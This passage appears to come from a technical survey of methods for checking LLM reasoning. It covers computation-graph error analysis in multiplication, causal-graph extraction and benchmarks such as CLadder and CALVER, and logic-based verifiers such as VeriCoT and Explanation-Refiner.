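The model was not trained on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, and 82.3% of its correct answers to these problems had at least one error in the computation graph. There can't have been many correct answers, since the model failed on almost all problems larger than those in its training.

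### Do the errors show memorized patterns?

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match parts of a new problem to computations they saw in training, without learning the general procedure. The verdicts by layer are weak evidence for this. If a model makes one early mistake and then calculates correctly, every later node that depends on the mistake is a propagation error, so propagation errors will tend to outnumber local errors in any deep graph. The fall in fully correct nodes could also come from ordinary slips. Someone who knows long multiplication but slips in 2% of steps will complete 50 steps correctly 36% of the time, and 100 steps only 13% of the time.

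The paper's own theory relies on this kind of accumulation. Suppose a step from a right value goes wrong with probability ε, and a step from a wrong value gets back to the right one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, the upper bound on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 2% and c = 0.1%, that is about 5%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is small because a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by chance. But a model that rereads and corrects its work has a larger c, and with c = 20% and the same ε, the bound approaches 91%. The argument therefore applies best to models that write each step once and don't revise it.

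The fine-tuning results are harder to explain by slips. A slip rate low enough for near-perfect scores on small products would not cause almost total failure on slightly larger ones. GPT-3 had evidently not learned a procedure that works for numbers of every size. However, it might have learned a procedure tied to particular digit positions, which would also fail on longer numbers but would not consist of memorized computations.

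The most direct evidence for matching is that parts of the computation graph appeared in the training data much more often when the model's final answer was right. For each node, Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for the subgraph made up of that node and all its ancestors. The result is a correlation, and common subgraphs may just be easier, for example because they involve zeros or few carries.

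The measure may also be circular. Its formal definition takes the subgraphs from the graph the model wrote, and a subgraph containing an error such as 7 × 4 = 27 can't appear in correct training data. Wrong answers would therefore score lower whatever caused them. Elsewhere the paper describes the subgraphs as the computations *needed* to solve the problem, which would avoid the circularity.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, object that such studies leave "pattern matching" undefined and use tasks that models can generalize on in several ways. In multiplication, for instance, a model that has seen 7 × 49 could answer 49 × 7 because order doesn't matter. They propose a testable definition in which two fragments of input are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changed the output in the training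 data. Pattern matching can then generalize only to inputs that such swaps connect to a training example.

To test this, Chang and colleagues trained small models on random lookup tables, which lack the regularities of arithmetic. Accuracy on inputs outside the reachable set stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the models trained. On inputs inside the set, models learned faster when more examples supported the swap. Models therefore do match patterns in this sense, with predictable limits, but nobody has shown that this explains how GPT-3 multiplies.

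Failure after ordinary training also doesn't show that a network *can't* multiply. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer network on examples with written steps and gradually removed the steps. By the end, it wrote only the answer and reached 100% accuracy on four-digit by four-digit products. The same network trained on answers alone stayed below 1%, as did a 12-layer network. The obstacle was the training method rather than the network's size or basic design. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, and reports that 321 parameters are enough with a two-dimensional layout.

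### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Newer models can multiply numbers that were too long for GPT-4. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by its load, which is the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros, the largest size in *Faith and Fate*, have a load of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to that load and began to falter only at around 360, with two ten-digit numbers.

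Other models did much worse. On a fitted curve for problems typed as numerals, accuracy fell to 50% at a load of about 69 for GPT-5.4, 70 for Grok 4.20 and 53 for GPT-4o. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 64. Gemini also wrote at least ten times as much as the others, so much of its lead may come from longer working.

Longer reasoning also helps on puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles and found that accuracy fell sharply as complexity increased. Larger models and more training data did little to prevent this, but longer reasoning with backtracking raised accuracy considerably, as the formula predicts for a larger c. GPT-5.6 Sol has since saturated the benchmark.

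Small models, at least, can still struggle with unfamiliar material. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes multiplication in base 7, which uses the usual procedure but different times tables. R1-7B, a small reasoning model, solved none of the four-digit problems on its first attempt and 26% within 32 attempts. It may have relied on memorized products, or just made frequent slips.

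### Correct work that does not fit

The verdicts depend on the assumption that there is one correct graph. Suppose a model calculates 7 × 49 by rounding up: 7 × 50 = 350, and 350 − 7 = 343. This is correct and easier than long multiplication. But neither 50 nor 350 occurs in the long-multiplication graph, and Dziri and colleagues treat any node missing from the correct graph as having a wrong value.

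The final 343 then has a wrong parent. If the checker accepts the subtraction, the 343 counts as a propagation error even though its value is right. If the checker rejects the subtraction because it is not a primitive of long multiplication, the 343 counts as a restoration error. Dziri and colleagues read restoration errors as signs of memorization, so the checker could mistake a sensible method for memorization.

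Scratchpads largely prevent this in multiplication. The risk seems greater in the puzzles, because a solver can often apply the clues in several valid orders and the correct graph contains only one. Some of the many restoration errors in the puzzles may be sound deductions made in a different order.

Models may not choose long multiplication when the method isn't specified. Balter and colleagues measured how readily two Qwen models continued into the opening words of three methods: multiplying column by column, splitting a number into parts, and rounding then correcting. Both models favored splitting, though the smaller one did so only slightly when the problem was given as text. If a model can choose its method, a checker would need a graph for every acceptable method or a way to build one from the model's text. Other researchers have trained models to output computation graphs, or linked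 the steps of free text into dependency graphs.

### Three graphs that need not agree

A restoration error may also mean that the written reasoning is unfaithful. A model that writes 27 + 6 = 34 may have remembered that 7 × 49 is 343, calculated 34 internally by some other route, or reached the right number by luck. In the first two cases, the written sum does not describe how the model got its result.

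It helps to distinguish three graphs. The first shows the steps of the task's algorithm, which for 7 × 49 are the nodes in the table above. The second shows the steps in the model's text, including any mistakes. The third shows the influences inside the network as it produces each word. *Faith and Fate* compares the first with the second. Dziri and colleagues note that they had no access to the models' activations, the internal values from which a network computes its output, so they could relate the text only to the text before it.

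The tiny network that Bai and colleagues trained shows that the written steps and the internal graph can differ. The steps in its training data went row by row. For 12 × 34, they gave 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the total of 408. Inside the trained network, Bai and colleagues found an acyclic graph with a different shape. The first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and the second layer collected the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. In 12 × 34, the pairs for the tens digit are 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which belong to different rows of the written method.

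Wrong answers can also provide clues about this internal work. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications to answer without written steps. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. The model probably tracks parity and rough size separately from the exact digits, because random slips in long multiplication would not favor digits of the correct parity. The Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine any model's internal computations.

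### Checking the network's own graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, first released in October 2025, tried to detect wrong steps from the internal graph. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, has four stages:

1. They replace certain blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with *transcoders*. A transcoder imitates the block but uses only 128 of 131,072 possible features at a time, which makes it easier to see what each feature responds to.
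2. For each written step, they build an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are input words or word fragments, active features and possible next words, and its edges show how strongly one node influences another.
3. They cut the graph down to its most influential parts and summarize it in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
4. A classifier learns from labeled examples which summaries go with incorrect steps.

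The steps came from Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false), arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A larger Llama model judged each step, and for the two kinds of expression a program had to agree with its label. The scores below give the chance, as a percentage, that the method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50:

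| Source of steps | Steps | Incorrect | Circuit-based method | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The internal graph therefore contains information about errors that the other methods miss. But the classifier is still far from usable for detecting errors, because when it catches 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also flags 37.09% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps with 12 errors, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

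Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first error in a rationale because annotators mostly disagreed about those steps. This excludes almost all propagation errors. The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on Boolean expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three sets together restored most of the performance, so the method seems to need labeled errors from each type of task.

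The classifier uses patterns in earlier examples to estimate whether a step is wrong. It can't determine this exactly, as a solver or a comparison with a correct graph can, because nobody has a correct internal graph to compare with. It also doesn't test faithfulness, since a correct step with a normal-looking internal graph could still misdescribe the computation behind it.

In two experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed the computation. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. They found a very active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. For −(5 + 4 × 9), they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the answer changed from −42 to the correct −41.

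These features clearly affected what the model did next, but a feature in the last layer is close to the output, so it may have promoted the word "multiply" after other parts of the network had already chosen the operation. Two hand-picked cases can't show how often such repairs would work. The method also takes far more computation than reading the text or the activations directly, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool, not a practical checker.

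## Causal graphs drawn from what models say

A rationale about causes can easily answer the wrong question, even if all its statements are true and its sums are correct. Suppose students who attend a revision class pass an exam more often than students who don't. The difference in pass rates is real, but it may not measure the effect of the class, because keen students may be more likely both to attend and to pass. A causal graph shows which comparison would measure that effect.

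### What the arrows and the gaps mean

Each arrow in a causal graph stands for a direct effect, and a list of causal claims can contain the same information as those arrows. Most of what the graph adds comes from the arrows that are missing.

The graph smoking → cancer → X-ray shadow has no arrow from smoking straight to the shadow. It therefore implies that once you know whether a patient has cancer, knowing whether they smoke doesn't help you predict the X-ray. This is a conditional independence, which you can test against data. The two claims "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes shadows" don't imply it, since smoking might also cause shadows in some other way. This makes translation harder, because a translator who leaves out an arrow denies a direct connection that the writer may simply not have mentioned.

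The graph also determines which variables an analyst must adjust for. A confounder is a variable that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. To adjust for it, the analyst compares people who have the same value of the confounder, then averages the results over the whole population.

Let X be whether a student attends the class, Y whether the student passes, and Z whether the student does the homework. Homework habits affect both attendance and passing, and the class affects passing. Half of all students do the homework, including 80% of those who attend the class and 20% of those who don't. The chances of passing are:

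| | No homework (Z=0) | Homework (Z=1) |
|---|---|---|
| No class (X=0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Class (X=1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The pass rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72 among students who attend and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 among those who don't. The raw difference is 0.44, but some of it comes from the homework.

The effect of the class is the difference between making everyone attend, written do(X=1), and making no one attend, written do(X=0). As Z is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives

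P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = Σ_z [P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) − P(Y=1 | X=0, Z=z)] P(Z=z).

This is (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.20, less than half the raw difference.

### Catching a missing arrow

Suppose a model writes:

> The class and the homework both affect whether a student passes. The pass rate is 0.72 with the class and 0.28 without it, so the class raises the chance of passing by 0.44.

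The graph of this rationale has arrows from attendance (X) to passing (Y) and from Z to Y, but none from Z to X. Recomputing the sums reveals no error. Testing the method against the model's own graph reveals none either, because nothing in that graph affects both attendance and passing, so the raw difference is the right answer under it.

A program with the correct graph can catch the mistake by comparing the arrows and reporting that Z → X is missing, or by applying the backdoor test to the model's method. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as deleting the arrows that leave X and checking whether X and Y are then independent, given the variables the model adjusted for. In the correct graph, the path X ← Z → Y remains after the deletion, so adjusting for nothing fails the test and adjusting for Z passes.

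A program that lacks the correct graph can still check the model's graph against the data. The model's graph implies that attendance and homework are independent, but 80% of those who attend do the homework and only 20% of the others do, so the graph must be wrong.

This last check doesn't work if the model reverses the arrow instead of leaving it out. If the model writes that the class gets students to do their homework (X → Z), the raw difference of 0.44 would be the correct total effect, because homework would be one way the class helps. This graph joins every pair of variables, so it implies no independence that the data could contradict. The same numbers give an effect of 0.20 or 0.44 depending on the direction of one arrow. Determining that direction requires other knowledge, such as whether the students' homework habits formed before the class began.

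Adjusting for too much can also be a mistake. If the school gives a prize to everyone who attends or passes, every prize winner who skipped the class must have passed. Comparing only prize winners would make the class look harmful.

| Fault | How a program finds it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | compares graphs, or tests an implied independence | a reference graph or suitable data |
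| Extra arrow | compares graphs | a reference graph, since an extra arrow removes implications that data could contradict |
| Reversed arrow | compares graphs | a reference graph, though data or the order of events sometimes suffice |
| Cycle | follows the arrows | only the model's graph |
| Wrong adjustment set | applies the backdoor test | a graph that is correct where it matters |
| Wrong arithmetic | recomputes the result | the probabilities and the formula |

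### Graphs from yes-or-no answers

Mondorf and Plank's survey lists two papers as examples of parsing rationales into causal graphs, but neither paper did this. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) asked models short questions about pairs of variables and drew arrows according to the answers. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) used the same design and added numerical scores. It used chain-of-thought prompts only in a separate test, with questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" The graphs therefore show which causal claims a model agreed to, not how it reasoned.

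The researchers used six reference graphs with two to five variables each. The smallest has a single arrow, from altitude to temperature. They asked each model about every pair of variables in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 330 questions per model. Two of the wordings, "Does X cause Y?" and "Does X influence Y?", specify a direction, while the other three, such as "Are X and Y causally related?", do not.

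*Causal Parrots* measures the distance between each model's graph and the reference graph, which is roughly the number of arrows that differ. These are the averages over the five wordings:

| Reference graph | Variables | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Luminous | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Driving | 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Recovery | 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
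| Health | 4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Cancer | 5 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 4.6 | – | 5.6 | 8.6 |

These are poor results. The standard Cancer and Earthquake graphs have four arrows each, so a graph with no arrows would have a distance of 4 and beat every model on both. GPT-3 tended to draw too few arrows, while Luminous and OPT tended to connect nearly everything.

The method causes part of the trouble. The Cancer graph has an arrow from smoking to cancer and another from cancer to the X-ray result. A model that says "yes" when asked whether smoking influences the X-ray result is right, but its answer adds an arrow that the reference graph doesn't have. Willig and colleagues had a separate label for "Yes, indirectly", but *Causal Parrots* used a program that counted any answer beginning with "Yes" as a yes.

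Wording strongly affected GPT-3's answers. Its scores on the Altitude graph imply that it found the arrow under only one of the five wordings. OPT often chose a single, correct direction when the question asked about only one. Renaming a variable also changed some graphs. Luminous drew fewer arrows when "mobility" became "fitness", which is a different concept, but OPT drew more even when "age" became "aging".

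GPT-4 has no score for Earthquake because its answers didn't fit the format. Two of the variables are whether John and Mary call, and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about these people. The reply was sensible, but it doesn't show whether to draw an arrow.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal statements from their training text. They couldn't test this directly because they didn't have access to that text. Better scores from newer models on the same graphs would not refute the conjecture, because those models may have memorized the graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that this has happened with popular reference graphs, and its tests include the Cancer and Earthquake graphs.

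### CLadder and solutions in fixed stages

CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, comes closer to checking causal reasoning. A program chooses a causal graph, a question and some probabilities, computes the answer, and uses templates to put everything into English. As with PrOntoQA, the text is generated from a formal object, so every question has a correct graph. The questions have three levels: what people would observe, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different.

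Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt, CausalCoT, that makes a model write its solution in fixed stages. A marker can then grade each stage separately. For the revision class, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | Correct solution | Solution without Z → X |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y | Z → Y, X → Y |
| Query type | intervention | intervention |
| Formal query | pass rate under do(X=1) minus pass rate under do(X=0) | the same |
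| Data | pass rates by class and homework; share who do homework | pass rates by class |
| Estimand | difference within each homework group, averaged | raw difference |
| Arithmetic | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The estimand is the formula that expresses the causal quantity in terms of probabilities an analyst can observe. The second solution goes wrong in the first stage. The errors in the later stages follow from that mistake, so *Faith and Fate* would call them propagation errors.

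CLadder's own questions need only a yes-or-no answer. If the question were whether the class raises the chance of passing, both solutions would end in "yes", and a grader who checked only the answer would miss the mistake.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this weakness affects much of the benchmark. Many questions about effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and ignoring the graph. A random forest, a simple statistical model, scored 87% using only surface features of the questions. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, but removing the background conditions and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance with some or all of the probabilities removed.

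Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned patterns from CLadder's generator. Their results show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models can't reason causally. A model that has to answer yes or no without the necessary information will guess, and a good reasoner could also guess better than chance from the variable names and the remaining numbers. The leading models scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark, which supports the researchers' conclusion. However, the random forest scored 79.1% there after training only on CLadder, so at least some of the patterns also appear in CounterBench.

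Grading the stages would give better evidence, but the formulas are hard to grade because one causal quantity can take many forms. For example, among students with the same homework habits, the pass rate of those who attend equals the pass rate if all of them had to attend. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DoVerifier, a program that looks for a chain of valid steps from one formula to another. The steps come from ordinary probability and from do-calculus, three rules for when a graph allows an analyst to drop an observation, drop an intervention, or replace an intervention with an observation.

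On CLadder questions, only 58% of Mistral-7B's formulas matched the reference exactly, but DoVerifier accepted 94%. For Llama 3.1 8B, 57% matched exactly and DoVerifier accepted 73%. The difference was only 2 and 4 points for two other models, which mostly used the expected form. Grading by exact match can therefore greatly underestimate a model at this stage.

On real data, models seem to have the most difficulty with the details of a research design. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) graded a model's research design separately from its numerical estimate on 174 questions drawn from published studies and textbooks. The model chose the right general strategy in 81% of cases but got the full specification right in only 38%.

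### Checking a model against its own graph

Work from 2026 increasingly takes the graph from the model's written solution, usually by asking the model for it. One prompt in *Caliper* (2026) requires a list of arrows in a fixed format before any calculation. A program can read such a list without interpreting prose. Some other recent graphs have a different purpose. For example, *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) alters the input text to infer the concepts behind a model's predictions.

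Vaidya and colleagues built CALVER, the most complete checker of this kind. The model fills in six slots: graph, query, strategy, derivation record, computed result and answer. A program tests whether the graph is readable, whether the query matches the question, whether the adjustment set passes the backdoor test, and whether the answer matches the computed result. The program recomputes numerical effects but checks only the format of the derivation record. The model usually attempts each problem eight times, and CALVER picks the attempt that passes the most tests.

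Many graphs have several valid adjustment sets, and the backdoor test accepts any of them, unlike a comparison with an answer key. In one audit, 11 of the 21 valid answers that CALVER chose differed from the benchmark's answer.

The checks are strongest when the problem supplies a correct graph. In an audit of questions about whether an effect exceeds a threshold, 585 of 2,376 solutions passed all six tests, but 51 of those were wrong. In 45 of the wrong solutions, the effect was too close to the threshold, and in the other six, the model had adjusted for the suspected cause itself. Vaidya and colleagues prove that two extra conditions rule out such errors when the graph and probabilities are correct.

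When the model has to work out the graph from a text, CALVER checks each solution against its own graph, so the rationale about the revision class could pass every test with its answer of 0.44. Vaidya and colleagues point out that one missing arrow from a confounder can reverse a verdict even if nearly all the other arrows are right. A mistake in a part of the graph that doesn't bear on the question, though, may do no harm.

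They tested this with texts that described known graphs more or less directly:

| How the text presents the graph | Exact graph recovered | Most common answer correct | CALVER's choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| States every arrow | 83% | 50.8% | 75.0% |
| Explains the mechanisms | 37% | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Tells a story with distractions | 34% | 33.3% | 50.9% |

CALVER clearly improved the choice between attempts, but about half of its choices were still wrong for the two less direct kinds of text. Ordinary prose is probably harder than these texts, because the researchers kept only those from which a second extraction recovered the original graph. In a separate set of texts, exact recovery of the graph fell from 39% when the text stated the arrows to 6% when it told a story. The researchers tested fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

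He and colleagues found the same limit when they used a model's own graph to give it feedback. The feedback helped less when the graph was wrong. With feedback, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 73% to 93%, although they note that simply asking again may explain some of the gain. *NoisyCausal* (2026) traces some wrong answers to reversed arrows and adds a separate step to verify the graph, but a language model carries out that step, so it isn't an exact test.

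### Causal claims in ordinary prose

Ordinary language often doesn't show which causal arrows to draw. "Students who attend the class do their homework more often" is consistent with an arrow in either direction, or with a third variable that affects both. "Because" is especially troublesome in a rationale, since it can introduce evidence as well as a cause. In "The road must be icy, because cars are skidding", the skidding is evidence of the ice, but the ice causes the skidding. A translator that always draws an arrow from the clause after "because" to the clause before it would get the direction wrong.

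Whether an effect is direct also depends on which other variables are in the graph. Smoking affects the X-ray directly in a graph that leaves out cancer, and indirectly in one that includes it. Few rationales define their terms as carefully as *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents. To prevent confusion, its instructions give the number of variables, limit the answer to direct effects, exclude associations that come only from a common cause, and define "A causes B" to mean that intervening on A would directly change B.

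*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recover causal graphs from 292 academic papers. Although the papers were written by people rather than models, they show how hard the extraction is. The researchers removed each paper's causal diagram from the text and used it as the reference graph. These graphs had 25 variables and 37 arrows on average. The researchers told the models how many variables each graph had, because the same text can support many levels of detail.

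The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 out of 1 overall. Its precision was 0.853, a measure that gives credit for arrows supported by either the text or the reference graph. Its recall, the weighted share of reference arrows it found, was only 0.305. The main fault was missing arrows, since under 1.1% of the matched arrows were reversed. Giving the models the names of all the variables helped only a little. Scores on the papers that mentioned the fewest variables were about half those on the papers that mentioned the most.

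Some of these omissions may reflect reasonable differences of opinion, since a diagram in a paper is only one way to represent its argument. Cycles can also be correct, since about 90% of the reference graphs contained feedback loops, which the backdoor test for acyclic graphs can't handle.

One case from the study shows that a model's final graph may not match its rationale. A paper on farming in China treated rainfall, sunshine and arable land as causes of grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left it out of the final graph, and it connected arable land to cash crops instead of grain. A checker that read only the final graph would miss the mention of rainfall.

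## Open-ended text translated into logic: VeriCoT

VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks rationales written in the model's own words, on subjects such as medicine and tax law. It doesn't need the fixed format that the PrOntoQA parser and the multiplication scratchpads depend on, or the list of arrows that most of the causal checkers ask the model for. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 tests whether the step follows from what came before.

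Ordinary reasoning omits many premises, such as that a father is a parent, so a strict solver would reject almost every rationale. VeriCoT therefore also has a language model supply the missing premises. Many more rationales then pass, but a pass is harder to interpret.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

A model first rewrites the rationale as a list of self-contained steps. VeriCoT then goes through the list in order and keeps a store of accepted formulas, which starts out empty. If K is the store and F is the formula for the new step, the procedure is:

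1. A language model tries to translate the step using only the existing vocabulary, meaning the names, predicates and functions that earlier steps introduced. It writes in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers that combines logic with arithmetic.
2. If the vocabulary is too small, the model declares new terms and tries again, up to three times. If it still can't translate the step, VeriCoT reports the step as *untranslatable*.
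3. Z3 tests whether K entails ¬F. If it does, VeriCoT reports a *contradiction*.
4. Z3 tests whether K entails F. If it does, the step passes and F joins the store.
5. If K entails neither, a language model proposes premises that would support the step, drawn from the question, a source document or common sense. Z3 discards any that contradict the store. If the remaining premises and K together entail F, the step passes. Otherwise VeriCoT reports it as *ungrounded*.
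6. Optionally, a language model judges the premises. It checks whether the source supports those that supposedly came from a document, and whether the commonsense ones are acceptable.

VeriCoT tries the existing vocabulary first because Z3 treats predicates with different names as unrelated, even if they mean the same thing. If one step used LivesWith and the next used ResidesWith, the second step could not build on the first.

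A rationale passes only if all its steps do. The algorithm printed in Feng and colleagues' paper still adds an ungrounded step to the store, so later steps that correctly build on it can pass. This helps show which step first went wrong, much as *Faith and Fate* separates local errors from propagation errors. But a false ungrounded step could also make a later, true step look like a contradiction. *LogicTrack* avoids this by storing only conclusions that pass. It also checks each step while the model is still writing.

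### Charlie and the benefit rule

Feng and colleagues explain the procedure with a simplified example. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants benefits to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step | Formula | Premise added |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
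| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x,y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)), from common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)) | the same rule with "< 21", from the document |
| Therefore, Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

The second step needs new vocabulary, because nothing in the first step refers to age. The model declares a function for a person's age in a given year and then translates the step. The store still contains no facts about age, so the step is neither entailed nor contradicted. Once the commonsense premise is added, the step follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The third step follows from the document's more generous rule, because anyone 18 or younger is under 21. The conclusion then follows from the store.

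Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report it as inconsistent because the age premise contradicts it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the ICLR version of the paper. This is a mistake, because a ten-year-old is both at most 15 and at most 18, so the two claims are compatible. The premise doesn't entail "at most 15" either, so the step is ungrounded by the algorithm's definitions.

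The premises would contradict the step only if they also included a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least one less than the current year minus the birth year. Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18. VeriCoT would report the contradiction only if this limit was already in the store, because it tests for contradictions before it looks for new premises. The step fails either way, but a reader learns less from "ungrounded" than from a contradiction, because "ungrounded" means only that VeriCoT found no support.

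### What the failure reports can mean

Feng and colleagues give one real example of each report. In all three, the model's final answer was right.

The *ungrounded* example comes from ProofWriter, a collection of small sets of facts and rules in simple English. The question was whether the mouse visits the rabbit. The model correctly concluded that it does, but also said that the only eating relationship was the mouse eating the tiger. VeriCoT found no support for this claim, which is false because the problem states that the rabbit eats the dog. That fact was not in the store when Z3 ran the contradiction test, so VeriCoT labeled the claim ungrounded instead of detecting the contradiction.

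The next three steps passed, but their translations made the test empty. One of them concluded that the mouse is big, for two reasons: the tiger visits the mouse, and the mouse is big if anything visits it. The formula was

(Visits(tiger, mouse) ∧ ∀x (Visits(x, mouse) → Big(mouse))) → Big(mouse).

This formula is true in every situation, including those where the tiger never visits the mouse. It weakens the sentence's claim that the mouse is big to a claim that the mouse is big *if* the two reasons hold. The other two steps have the same form. The reasoning was sound here, but Z3 would have passed these steps even if the reasons had been false.

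The *contradiction* example comes from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The store contained the statements that these pores let through only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and that large therapeutic molecules are heavier than this. The last step on VeriCoT's list was that the pores let "therapeutic macromolecules" through, which contradicts those statements.

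However, the model had written "therapeutic molecules" in its conclusion. The system introduced the word "macromolecules" when it rewrote the rationale as a list of steps. Reading "molecules" as "macromolecules" is possible, because the rationale had just mentioned large molecules passing through a related route. But the contradiction depends on that reading, since a drug lighter than 1,000 daltons would cause no conflict.

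After seeing the report, the model wrote a new rationale based on one particular pore, Cx43, and this version passed. Its formulas include four statements:

- Every macromolecule can pass through a Cx43 channel.
- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.
- Nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons can pass through a connexin hemichannel.
- Every macromolecule is heavier than 1,000 daltons.

These can all be true only if there are no macromolecules or no Cx43 channels. The store included no statement that macromolecules exist, so Z3 could satisfy the formulas with a case in which there are none, and the check no longer detected the conflict.

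The *untranslatable* example is a tax question from SARA, a dataset about applying statutes to short cases. Alice paid Bob for farm work, and the question was whether a section on agricultural labor applied. One step contained a reasonable caveat, that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic can't express "might", so the whole rationale failed. When the model tried again, it left the caveat out and passed.

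Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models make too many unsupported assumptions. It could also mean that the premise generator often missed support that existed.

### Sentences as claims or as axioms

VeriCoT treats each sentence of a rationale as a claim to prove. An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, treats the sentences of an explanation as axioms, which the proof can assume. Quan, Valentino and colleagues designed it to check explanations of why one sentence follows from another (*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, 2024). An explanation E is valid when E and the given sentence p together entail the conclusion h.

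In one example, p is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", h is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument". A language model translates the explanation into the axiom ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x)). The model also turns p and h into a theorem and drafts a proof for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The translation represents the playing as an event e, written Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y), where x is the woman and y is the violin. This keeps track of who does what to whom in sentences with several verbs.

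If the proof fails, the model receives the failed line and rewrites the explanation, up to ten times. With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Valid at first | Valid after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 36% | 84% |
| QASC | usually 2 | 12% | 55% |
| WorldTree | 1 to 16 | 2% | 37% |

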